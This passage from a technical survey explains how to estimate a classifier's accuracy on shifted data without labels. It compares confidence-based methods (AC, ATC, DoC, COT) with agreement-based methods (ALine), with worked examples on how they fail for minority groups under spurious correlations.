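The same ten target pictures give estimates of 82%, 72%, 60%, 69% and 50%. If all ten were waterbirds on land, the true accuracy would be 20%, and even the lowest estimate would be 30 points too high.

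Such a set also breaks the assumption behind COT, because all of its pictures belong to one class. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set. If a model labels every waterbird on land correctly and with complete certainty, COT has to relabel 77% of the pictures as landbirds to restore the source proportions, so it estimates an accuracy of 23%. An equally certain model that gets only 57% of the pictures right needs far less relabelling, so COT estimates its accuracy at 66% and ranks it above the better model.

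Deng and colleagues compare these estimators with two scores that give an accuracy only after the tester relates them to accuracy on labelled datasets. Both start from a matrix with one row per picture and one column per class. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the matrix of probabilities, divided by a constant. It is high when the predictions are both confident and spread evenly over the classes. On a set of waterbirds only, the dependence on an even spread has the same effect as in COT. A completely certain model scores 0.71 if it is always right and 1 if it calls half of the birds landbirds. MaNo converts the model's raw outputs into probabilities in a slightly different way, raises them to the fourth power, averages them and takes the fourth root. This score rises with the model's confidence, whichever class it predicts.

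### Temperature scaling and when average confidence is enough

Since many networks are overconfident, testers usually correct the confidences before using them. The standard method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues described in 2017. A network computes a raw number $z_j$ for each class, called a logit, and converts these into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the conversion:

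$$f_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

The tester chooses the $T$ that best fits the probabilities to the labels of held-out source data. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. In a two-class task with $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and 0.60 becomes 0.55. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

Temperature scaling can greatly reduce the error of average confidence (AC). On newly collected photographs and sketches of the objects in ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, Garg and colleagues found that it reduced the error from 18.1 points to 6.0. It does not change the ATC estimate in a two-class task, because dividing the logits by $T$ preserves the order of the confidences and the same examples fall below the threshold. With more classes, the order can change, and so can the estimate.

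Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, worked out when a model's average confidence is good enough to estimate its accuracy. If the model is calibrated on the target data, each prediction is like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "correct" with a probability equal to the confidence. The average confidence approaches the true accuracy as the number of target examples grows, and the tester can also calculate a range for the number of correct predictions in a batch.

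In this situation ATC can be worse than the simple average (AC). Kivimäki and colleagues simulated a model by drawing confidences first and then making each prediction correct with probability equal to its confidence, which makes the model calibrated by construction. They gradually changed the mix of confidences until accuracy had fallen from 89.7% to 83.8%. AC followed the change, while ATC's estimates fell increasingly below the true accuracy. With their settings, the ATC threshold works out at about 0.80 and the final estimate at about 81%. Most of the examples the shift added had middling confidence. About half of these were correct, but nearly all fell below the threshold, so ATC counted them as errors.

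DoC and AC give the same estimate for a calibrated model, because there is no miscalibration to correct. Otherwise, AC is off by the model's overconfidence on the target data, and DoC is off by the difference between that and its overconfidence on the source data. DoC is therefore more accurate when an overconfident model's target overconfidence is more than half its source overconfidence. Kivimäki and colleagues give a stricter condition, writing that DoC can be the better of the two only if the miscalibration gets worse in the target setting. But if the model is overconfident by 10 points on the source data and by 8 on the target data, DoC is off by 2 points and AC by 8.

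The evidence on temperature scaling is also somewhat inconsistent. Garg and colleagues found that it improved nearly all estimates, but Kivimäki and colleagues report that AC did better without it in earlier experiments by Guillory and colleagues.

The condition that the model must be calibrated on the target data is hard to meet for a minority group. A tester can fit $T$ only on labelled data, which come from the source and are mostly majority examples. $T$ is also a single number for all pictures, so it cannot lower confidence on one group and leave it alone on another. The earlier model is calibrated overall at a confidence of 0.95 but gets only 10 of 20 minority examples right. Temperature scaling would not change its confidences, and AC and DoC would both estimate its accuracy on the minority group at 95%. The coin-toss calculation would put the number of correct predictions between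 17 and 20 with 95% probability, although the true number is 10, because the range accounts only for chance variation and not for the possibility that the confidences are wrong for this group.

AC estimates also can't fall below 50% in a two-class task, because the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5. For the blond men in CelebA, where Sagawa and colleagues measured an accuracy of 41.1%, AC would be too high by at least 8.9 points even with the best possible calibration. Temperature scaling can lower the estimate towards 50% but not below it, whereas ATC estimates can fall below 50%.

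### Results on benchmarks

Garg and colleagues compared the methods in 2022 on a broad set of images and texts. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points after temperature scaling. The ATC figures use the negative-entropy score.

| Target data | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: new photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from later years, by region | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
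| Entity-13, familiar subpopulations | 10.9 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Entity-13, unseen subpopulations | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30, unseen subpopulations | 26.3 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |
| CivilComments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |

ATC was clearly the best of the three, with an average error of only 0.8 points on the ImageNet shifts even though it uses no target labels. Its errors were much larger on unseen subpopulations, at about 7 to 18 points. The four datasets in these rows come from BREEDS, a collection that groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and uses different members of each for training and testing. For example, a model might learn the class "dog" from golden retrievers and then have to recognise huskies. This problem resembles the forest with unfamiliar species and is different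 from a spurious correlation.

The regression that Guillory and colleagues proposed for DoC helped in part. Garg and colleagues fitted it on labelled, shifted images of familiar subpopulations and applied it to unseen ones. This reduced the error from 24.3 points to 13.7 on Living-17 and from 29.9 to 18.1 on Nonliving-26. ATC with the plain confidence score, which needed no labelled target data, was more accurate on Living-17, with an error of 10.1, and slightly less accurate on Nonliving-26, with an error of 19.4.

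CivilComments is the dataset most relevant to minority groups. The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and each target set contains the comments that mention a particular demographic identity, such as Muslim or female. These sets still mix toxic and harmless comments, so the error on either type alone could be much larger than the average of 7 points.

Lu and colleagues repeated much of the comparison a year later with different image networks. On the unseen subpopulations of Entity-13, Entity-30 and Nonliving-26, COTT's estimates were off by 5.5, 5.9 and 10.5 points, while ATC's were off by 9.5, 8.6 and 16.6. Their plots of individual estimates show that an estimator can be far off on some sets even when its average error looks tolerable. For some of the Nonliving-26 sets, ATC predicted an error of around 10% when the model was wrong on almost every image.

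The order was reversed on CivilComments, where DoC was off by 1.0 points, COT by 1.2, AC by 1.5, ATC by 2.3 and COTT by 4.7. Lu and colleagues attribute COTT's poor result to class shares that differ between source and target in this dataset. AC's error is harder to explain. It was 1.5 points in their experiments but 11.0 in those of Garg and colleagues, although both used the same type of language model and temperature scaling. An error reported in one paper may therefore not carry over to another setting, even on the same dataset.

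Deng and colleagues (2025) compared twelve scores by how well a straight line fit the relationship between each score and true accuracy, measured by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit. The nuclear norm averaged 0.98. ATC averaged 0.89 but varied widely. It was 0.99 for one network on images with simulated fog, flash and blur, and 0.41 for another network on a different set of corrupted images. The nuclear norm and COT became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, while AC and DoC remained reliable.

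When used to rank models, ATC had an average rank correlation of 0.94 on shifted versions of ImageNet. On tissue slides that the models had to check for tumours, ATC's average was 0.11, while the nuclear norm's was 0.77. So it is hard to know in advance which estimator will suit a new dataset.

### A toy model in which ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for ATC that directly addresses spurious correlations. Put in terms of birds, their toy model describes each picture by two numbers. The first, $x_{\text{inv}}$, describes the bird itself. It is spread evenly between $\gamma$ and $c$ for waterbirds and between $-c$ and $-\gamma$ for landbirds, so its sign always identifies the type of bird. The second, $x_{\text{sp}}$, is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. In the source data, the background usually matches the bird.

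The classifier computes the weighted sum $w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}x_{\text{sp}}$ and predicts "waterbird" if it is positive. Its confidence increases with the sum's distance from zero. A classifier with $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$ would make no mistakes, but training on a finite sample typically leaves some weight on the background.

With $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$, $w_{\text{sp}} = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the sum for a waterbird on water is $x_{\text{inv}} + 0.5$, which is at least 0.6, so the model is always right. For a waterbird on land, the sum is $x_{\text{inv}} - 0.5$, which is negative whenever $x_{\text{inv}}$ is below 0.5, so the model gets $0.4/0.9 = 44.4\%$ of this group wrong. By symmetry, the model is always right for landbirds on land and has the same 44.4% error rate for landbirds on water.

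ATC now needs a threshold that leaves as many source examples below it as there are errors. The sum is never more than 0.5 away from zero in the minority groups and never less than 0.6 away in the majority groups. All the examples below the threshold will therefore be minority examples, and they must make up 44.4% of the minority. That puts the threshold at a distance of 0.2 from zero, which corresponds to values of $x_{\text{inv}}$ between 0.3 and 0.7 for waterbirds on land:

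| $x_{\text{inv}}$ of a waterbird on land | Prediction | Position relative to threshold | Share if $c = 1$ | Share if $c = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | wrong | above | 22.2% | 40% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | wrong | below | 22.2% | 40% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | right | below | 22.2% | 20% |
| 0.7 to 1.0 | right | above | 33.3% | 0% |

If the target data consist entirely of minority examples, ATC estimates an error of 22.2% + 22.2% = 44.4%, which is the true error. The same threshold also gives the true error for any other mix of groups, because no majority example is wrong or below the threshold.

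ATC doesn't identify the individual mistakes here. Half of the examples below the threshold are classified correctly, and half of the errors lie above it. The estimate is right because these two kinds of exception cancel out. In general,

$$\text{ATC error} - \text{true error} = P(\text{right, below } t) - P(\text{wrong, above } t).$$

Fitting the threshold makes the difference zero on the source data as a whole. ATC is accurate on the target data if the two terms still match there.

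The toy model also shows why ATC can do better than average confidence. Multiplying both weights by ten changes neither the predictions nor the order of the confidences, so ATC's estimate is still correct. But average confidence on the all-minority set rises from 56%, which happens to be almost exactly the true accuracy, to 85%.

With a finite sample the threshold is itself an estimate. The guarantee of Garg and colleagues is that, with probability $1-\delta$, ATC is off by at most

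$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{n(1-p_{\text{sp}})}},$$

where $n$ is the number of held-out source examples and $p_{\text{sp}}$ the share of them in which the background matches the bird. The denominator is the expected number of minority examples in the source data. With 4,000 source examples, 5% of them in minority groups, the bound at 95% probability is 16 points. A scarcity of minority examples therefore limits ATC even in a setting made for it, although the tester does not need to know which examples they are.

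The result no longer holds if the pictures within a group change. Suppose waterbirds in the target setting are harder to recognise, so that $x_{\text{inv}}$ now runs only from 0.1 to 0.6. The last column of the table gives the new shares. The true error on waterbirds on land is 80%, but the ATC estimate is 60%. The shift removed many of the correct predictions below the threshold and increased the share of errors above it, so the two no longer cancel out. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this failure.

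### Confident mistakes on minority groups

In the toy model, conflicting evidence lowers confidence, so the least confident examples all come from the minority groups, where all the errors are. This often isn't true of real networks. In a real dataset, many majority pictures are blurred, badly lit or otherwise hard, and they receive low confidence too. A network that relies heavily on the background can also label a waterbird on land "landbird" with as much confidence as it labels an actual landbird.

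Suppose a source dataset has 9,500 majority and 500 minority examples. The model gets 285 of the first and 200 of the second wrong, so ATC sets its threshold to leave 485 examples below it. If 385 of those are majority examples, the result is as follows:

| | Examples | Errors | Below threshold | True error | ATC error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | 285 | 385 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Minority | 500 | 200 | 100 | 40.0% | 20.0% |
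| All | 10,000 | 485 | 485 | 4.85% | 4.85% |

ATC is exact on the source data, so its overall estimate there gives the tester no sign of a problem. On a target set that contains only the minority group, it estimates 80% accuracy when the true figure is 60%. If half of the target examples are from the minority group, it estimates 88% instead of 78.5%. Only the groups' shares change in this example, as in the toy model. Fixed groups are therefore not enough to make ATC reliable, because the low scores also have to be in the groups where the errors are.

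Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured how confidence relates to errors within each group. They studied selective classification, in which a model predicts only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a person. They trained standard models on five datasets with known spurious correlations and recorded the accuracy of the remaining predictions as they raised the threshold.

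Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, as one would hope. On the worst group, the results varied:

| Dataset | Task and spurious attribute | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair color; gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; background | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung; support device in the X-ray | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
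| CivilComments | Toxicity; mention of Christianity | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another; negation words | Rises slowly |

On CelebA, the more confident the model was about an example from the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, confidence was informative for every group, but less so for the worst one. When the model answered only the half of all cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst.

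Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on the X-ray dataset can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed and untreated. If the model is confident in many of these mistakes, a rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor will miss them, and so will an estimator that counts uncertain cases.

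To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues look at each prediction's margin. This is the confidence, rescaled so that complete uncertainty is 0, with a plus sign if the prediction is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong. On all five datasets, the worst group's margins were shifted towards the negative side, and the group had disproportionately many confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and steadily worsens it if it starts below.

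A numerical example shows the link with ATC. Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the model is right on 97% of the majority and 40% of a minority that makes up 5% of the data. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least 0.88, its accuracy rises to 99.8% on the majority and falls to 32% on the minority. An ATC threshold that fits this source data exactly leaves about 26% of the minority examples below it, so ATC would estimate the minority accuracy at 74% instead of 40%. The model is less confident on the minority than on the majority, but its confidence falls much less than its accuracy.

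The theorem does not cover every case. In Waterbirds and the X-ray data, the model was right on more than half of the worst group, but the margins were skewed towards confident errors, and accuracy rose and then fell as the threshold increased.

Low accuracy on the worst group does not explain all of the gap either. For each threshold, Jones and colleagues built a baseline with the same total numbers of correct and incorrect answers, but with the withheld cases spread randomly across the groups. The real models did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst group. Withholding uncertain predictions removed errors mainly from groups where accuracy was already high. Monte Carlo dropout, which measures confidence by running the network several times with random parts switched off, gave similar results, so the problem is not confined to the usual way of computing confidence.

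Jones and colleagues also tested models trained with group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues that reduces the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. These models had similar accuracy on all groups, and their margin distributions differed much less between groups than those of models with standard training. Worst-group accuracy rose with the threshold on every dataset, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. A single ATC threshold should estimate minority accuracy better for such a model than for one with standard training. But group DRO requires group labels for the training data, and a tester who has those can also measure accuracy on each source group directly.

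## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Confidence estimators use the outputs of a single model. A tester can get more information by training the same network a second time, because when the two models give different answers for a picture, at least one is wrong. The simplest agreement method estimates the models' error rate as the share of pictures on which they disagree.

### Disagreement as an error rate

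Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* with pairs of networks that had the same design and settings. In some pairs the networks differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights or the order of the training examples. If each network has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0 to $2\varepsilon$, depending on how many mistakes they share. In practice it was close to $\varepsilon$. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

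| What differs between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Networks trained on the same images agree slightly more often than networks trained on different images, so the estimated error is about three percentage points too low. The estimate is still good for a method that needs only a second training run.

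In a two-class task, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each has error $\varepsilon$ and both are wrong on a share $s$ of the pictures, their disagreement rate is $2(\varepsilon - s)$. This equals the error only if $s = \varepsilon/2$, meaning that half of each model's mistakes are shared with the other. If the models share more than half, disagreement understates the error.

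Jiang and colleagues call the match the generalization disagreement equality. Averaged over training runs, it states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{h,h'}\big[P(h(x) \ne h'(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[P(h(x) \ne y)\big],$$

where $h$ and $h'$ come from independent runs. They prove that the equality holds if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. The ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of runs that predict it. Calibration then means that, among pictures that 80% of the runs label "landbird", 80% do show landbirds.

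The two-class case can be proved by grouping the pictures by the share $q$ of runs that label them "landbird". Two random runs disagree on a picture in a given group with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of the pictures in that group show landbirds, and a random run mislabels each of these with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ show waterbirds, and the run mislabels each of these with probability $q$. The expected error rate is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. Since this is true for every $q$, it is true for the whole dataset.

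With $q = 0.8$, the disagreement and the error are both 32%. If only half of these pictures show landbirds, the error rises to 50%, but the disagreement is still 32% because it doesn't depend on the labels.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. A tester must know that the ensemble is calibrated on the target data to know that disagreement equals error there. Checking calibration requires target labels, and a tester who has them can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the objection.

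Kirsch and Gal also simplify the proof, which makes the method easier to understand. The average disagreement between runs is the error the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true label probabilities. Using disagreement is thus similar to using average confidence, except that it relies on votes instead of a single network's probabilities. It depends on calibration in much the same way.

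Calibration on the source data does not necessarily carry over to new data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse on both test sets as Kirsch and Gal included pictures on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest where disagreement is high, which is where a tester most needs it.

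The method can work better than its theory suggests, though. In the same experiment, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off even as calibration worsened. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues ranked models by agreement, the rank correlation was higher on RxRx1, a set of cell images (0.979), than on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects (0.926), even though calibration was much worse on the cell images.

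Raw agreement is less dependable as an estimate of accuracy itself. Jiang and colleagues tested it on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, agreement approximately equaled accuracy across most changes of style, but not from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. Baek and colleagues used agreement to estimate the accuracy of networks of many designs and found an average error of 8.7 points on RxRx1, where the ranking by Yu and colleagues had been almost perfect.

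### Accuracy and agreement on the same line

Baek and colleagues proposed a method that requires agreement to change from source to target in the same way as accuracy does, even if the two are not equal. They started from accuracy-on-the-line, a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented in *Accuracy on the Line*. When the target accuracy of many models is plotted against their source accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. Miller and colleagues found this for satellite images, wildlife photographs, and new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The same line fitted models with different designs, settings and amounts of training.

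The line is straightest after a probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 50% to 61%. The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_t) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_s) + b.$$

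A tester who knew the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$ could calculate any model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. But fitting $a$ and $b$ directly requires models whose target accuracy is known, and measuring that accuracy requires target labels.

Baek and colleagues drew the same chart for agreement, with one point for each pair of networks. Across more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks, they observed three properties, which they call agreement-on-the-line:

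1. When accuracy lies close to a line ($R^2$ of at least 0.95), agreement does too.
2. The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When accuracy is only loosely linear ($R^2$ of at most 0.75), agreement is also only loosely linear.

| Target data | Accuracy: slope, intercept | $R^2$ | Agreement: slope, intercept | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.999 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 |
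| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.999 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.997 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.738 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |

The problem case in the table is CIFAR-10.2, where both correlations are nearly perfect but the slopes differ by more than chance would explain. For a model with 95% source accuracy, the accuracy line gives 83.6% on the target and the agreement line gives 87.6%. A tester without labels has only the agreement line and so cannot detect the four-point difference.

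The reason the lines match is not obvious. For most pairs of networks in these experiments, agreement does not equal accuracy on either the source or the target data, so the equality of Jiang and colleagues can't be the explanation. Baek and colleagues also tried other kinds of classifier, including random forests and nearest-neighbour methods. The accuracies of these classifiers fell on the same line as those of the networks, but their agreements generally fell on a different one.

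### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turn the finding into two estimators. ALine-S, the simpler one, works as follows:

1. Collect several networks trained for the task, and measure each one's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. For every pair of networks, compute agreement on the source data and on the unlabelled target data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a line through the pairs by least squares. This gives the estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$.
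4. For each network, calculate $\Phi\big(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_s) + \hat b\big)$, where $\Phi$ reverses the probit transform.

Suppose the fitted slope is 0.8, the intercept is −0.3 and a network's source accuracy is 95%. The probit of 95% is 1.645. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.316, and subtracting 0.3 leaves 1.016, which corresponds to a target accuracy of about 84.5%.

ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same source accuracy, even if one of them agrees with the others much less often on the target data. ALine-D uses this extra information. Write $u_h$ for the unknown probit of network $h$'s target accuracy. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, the intercept cancels out, and each pair of networks gives an equation:

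$$\frac{u_h + u_{h'}}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_t) + \hat a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_s(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_s(h'))}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_s)\right).$$

The right-hand side can be computed without target labels. The term in brackets measures the gap between the pair's source accuracy and source agreement, and the slope converts this gap to the target setting.

For example, suppose two networks have source accuracies of 95% and 94% and agree on 94% of the source pictures. Based on the line above, they should agree on 82.7% of the target pictures, and their target accuracy should average 83.6%. If they agree on only 81%, the equation lowers the estimated average to 82.0%. One equation isn't enough to determine which network is worse. Three networks form three pairs, which give three equations, just enough to solve for the three unknown accuracies. With more networks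 there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the accuracies that fit them best.

The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, were as follows. "Raw agreement" takes agreement itself as the estimate of accuracy.

| Target data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
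| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

Where agreement lies on a line, ALine-D's estimates are usually more accurate on average than ATC's, but mostly by a few tenths of a point, and ATC is clearly better on ImageNetV2. ATC tends to give poor estimates for networks with low target accuracy, while ALine-D works about equally well for good and bad networks. This consistency matters more than the average difference to someone trying to find out whether a model will fail.

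Baek and colleagues report an error of at most 2 points where agreement-on-the-line holds, which is slightly optimistic given the 3.93-point error on CIFAR-10.2. ALine-D is also much more accurate than ATC on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where agreement-on-the-line does not hold, and they leave the explanation to later research. On iWildCam, however, average confidence did better than ALine-D, with an error of only 4.46 points.

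### The built-in check

Before using ALine, a tester can check how closely the agreements follow a line. Baek and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage, because other estimators have no comparable way to tell when they will work. If agreement has a high $R^2$, the tester can assume that accuracy lies on the same line and reasonably choose the model with the highest source accuracy. If $R^2$ is low, as on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, there is little reason to trust the estimates. Baek and colleagues found that the pattern held across a wide range of networks and benchmarks, but they do not claim that it is universal.

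A bad result on this check is useful, but a good result is weaker evidence than it appears. For example, the check would give the same result in the two forests described earlier, because agreement is identical in both.

This problem also appears in experiments. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) tested random features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. On Camelyon17 and on corrupted versions of small ImageNet pictures, disagreement fell on a line but error showed no clear linear trend. They attribute this to a change in $p(y \mid x)$, which affects error but not disagreement. However, the deep networks that Baek and colleagues tested on Camelyon17 failed the check, so how informative the check is also depends on the models.

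### Assembling a set of models

Estimating one model's accuracy from agreement requires other models to compare it with. ALine-D needs at least three, and Baek and colleagues found that fewer than 15 are often enough. On foggy versions of CIFAR-10 images, the estimation error was below 1.8 points at every set size, and adding models did not reduce it. On CIFAR-10.1, the error fell quickly as the first models were added, then levelled off.

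The networks should differ in source accuracy, because points bunched together do not determine a slope. Varying the design of the networks helped on CIFAR-10.1 and the foggy pictures. On the satellite images, though, ten networks of the same design gave better estimates than ten of different designs.

Training one network and saving copies along the way takes less compute than training several networks. Baek and colleagues saved a CIFAR-10 network every five passes through the training data and applied ALine-D to the copies. Its accuracy estimates on CIFAR-10.1 were off by an average of 2.19 points, about twice the 1.11 for independently trained networks. For an ImageNet network with a copy from every pass, the average error on ImageNetV2 was 3.61 points instead of 2.06. This may be acceptable to a tester who lacks the compute for several training runs, but the averages include early, half-trained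 copies as well as the final model.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

People now usually build a classifier by briefly fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images or text. Fine-tuned copies of the same model start out almost identical, so they may also make the same mistakes on target data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines how to make the copies different enough for ALine to work.

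The study compares three ways of varying the copies. They can start with different random weights in the head, the final layer that turns the model's internal features into a prediction. They can train on the examples in different orders, or each can train on a different random 10% of them. The table shows ALine-D's error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 80% would be 8 percentage points.

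| Shift | Random heads | Different order | Different subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to corrupted pictures | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions on Wikipedia to questions on Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions on Wikipedia to questions on Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Sentence pairs from MNLI to pairs from SNLI | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only random heads reliably made the two lines match. The first row is for CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, with only its head fine-tuned. When the copies differed in the order or choice of examples, their agreement rates on clean and corrupted pictures still had a strong linear correlation, but the line was close to the diagonal. The copies agreed nearly as often on the corrupted pictures as on the clean ones, although their accuracy had fallen.

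A set of models with too little variety can pass the built-in check and still give estimates that are far too high. If the points lay exactly on the diagonal, the network in the worked example would get an estimated target accuracy of 95% instead of 84.5%. A high $R^2$ is therefore not enough, and the tester also has to know how the models came to differ.

Another way to get a varied set of models is to fine-tune several foundation models. For language tasks, the study combined versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and others, with up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Although these models were pretrained on different text, their accuracies fell on one line, and the agreement between them followed the same line. In contrast, earlier work had found that image models pretrained on different data can fall on different accuracy lines.

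With random heads, and with several base models for the text tasks, ALine-D was off by 3.6% on both the Amazon and the Reddit questions, while ATC was off by 24.4% and 19.1%. Results on images were more mixed. ALine-D was off by 8.4% on ImageNetV2, compared with 3.0% for ATC, and by 14.3% on satellite images, compared with 12.2%. These figures include only shifts where agreement had an $R^2$ above 0.95, so they show the error a tester can expect after a shift has passed that check.

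ALine did not work reliably for foundation models used without fine-tuning. However, the experiments with CLIP show that linear classifiers can satisfy agreement-on-the-line if they use a large network's features. The property is therefore less specific to neural networks than Baek and colleagues had suggested.

### What theory explains

For accuracy, there is a simple case in which an exact line follows. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, restate a theorem of Miller and colleagues about two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. In the source data, the inputs of class $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes their spread. In the target data, the mean is $\alpha$ times as large and the covariance $\gamma^2$ times as large. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$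 then has the accuracies

$$\mathrm{Acc}_s = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_t = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

After the probit transform, every linear classifier lies on a line through the origin with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. For example, if the means stay the same and the spread grows by a quarter, the slope is 0.8, and a classifier with 95% source accuracy gets 90.6% on the target. This also explains why the probit transform makes the relationship between source and target accuracy linear.

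The theorem requires the class means to keep their direction and the classes to keep their shape. If the means move in a new direction, two classifiers with the same source accuracy can have very different target accuracies. The means change direction between majority and minority examples because the background's contribution to the mean reverses while the bird's stays the same.

The theorem covers only accuracy. Lee and colleagues provide the main theoretical result on disagreement, which applies to random features models that predict a number instead of a class. They measure disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. If the models have more adjustable weights than training examples and no penalty on large weights, target disagreement is an exact linear function of source disagreement as model size varies. Prediction error follows a line with the same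 slope.

However, the intercepts can differ, which breaks the second property described by Baek and colleagues. In the worked example, an intercept of −0.2 instead of −0.3 would raise ALine's estimate from 84.5% to 86.8%. The relation is only approximately linear with a penalty on large weights, and it is not linear when the models have fewer weights than training examples.

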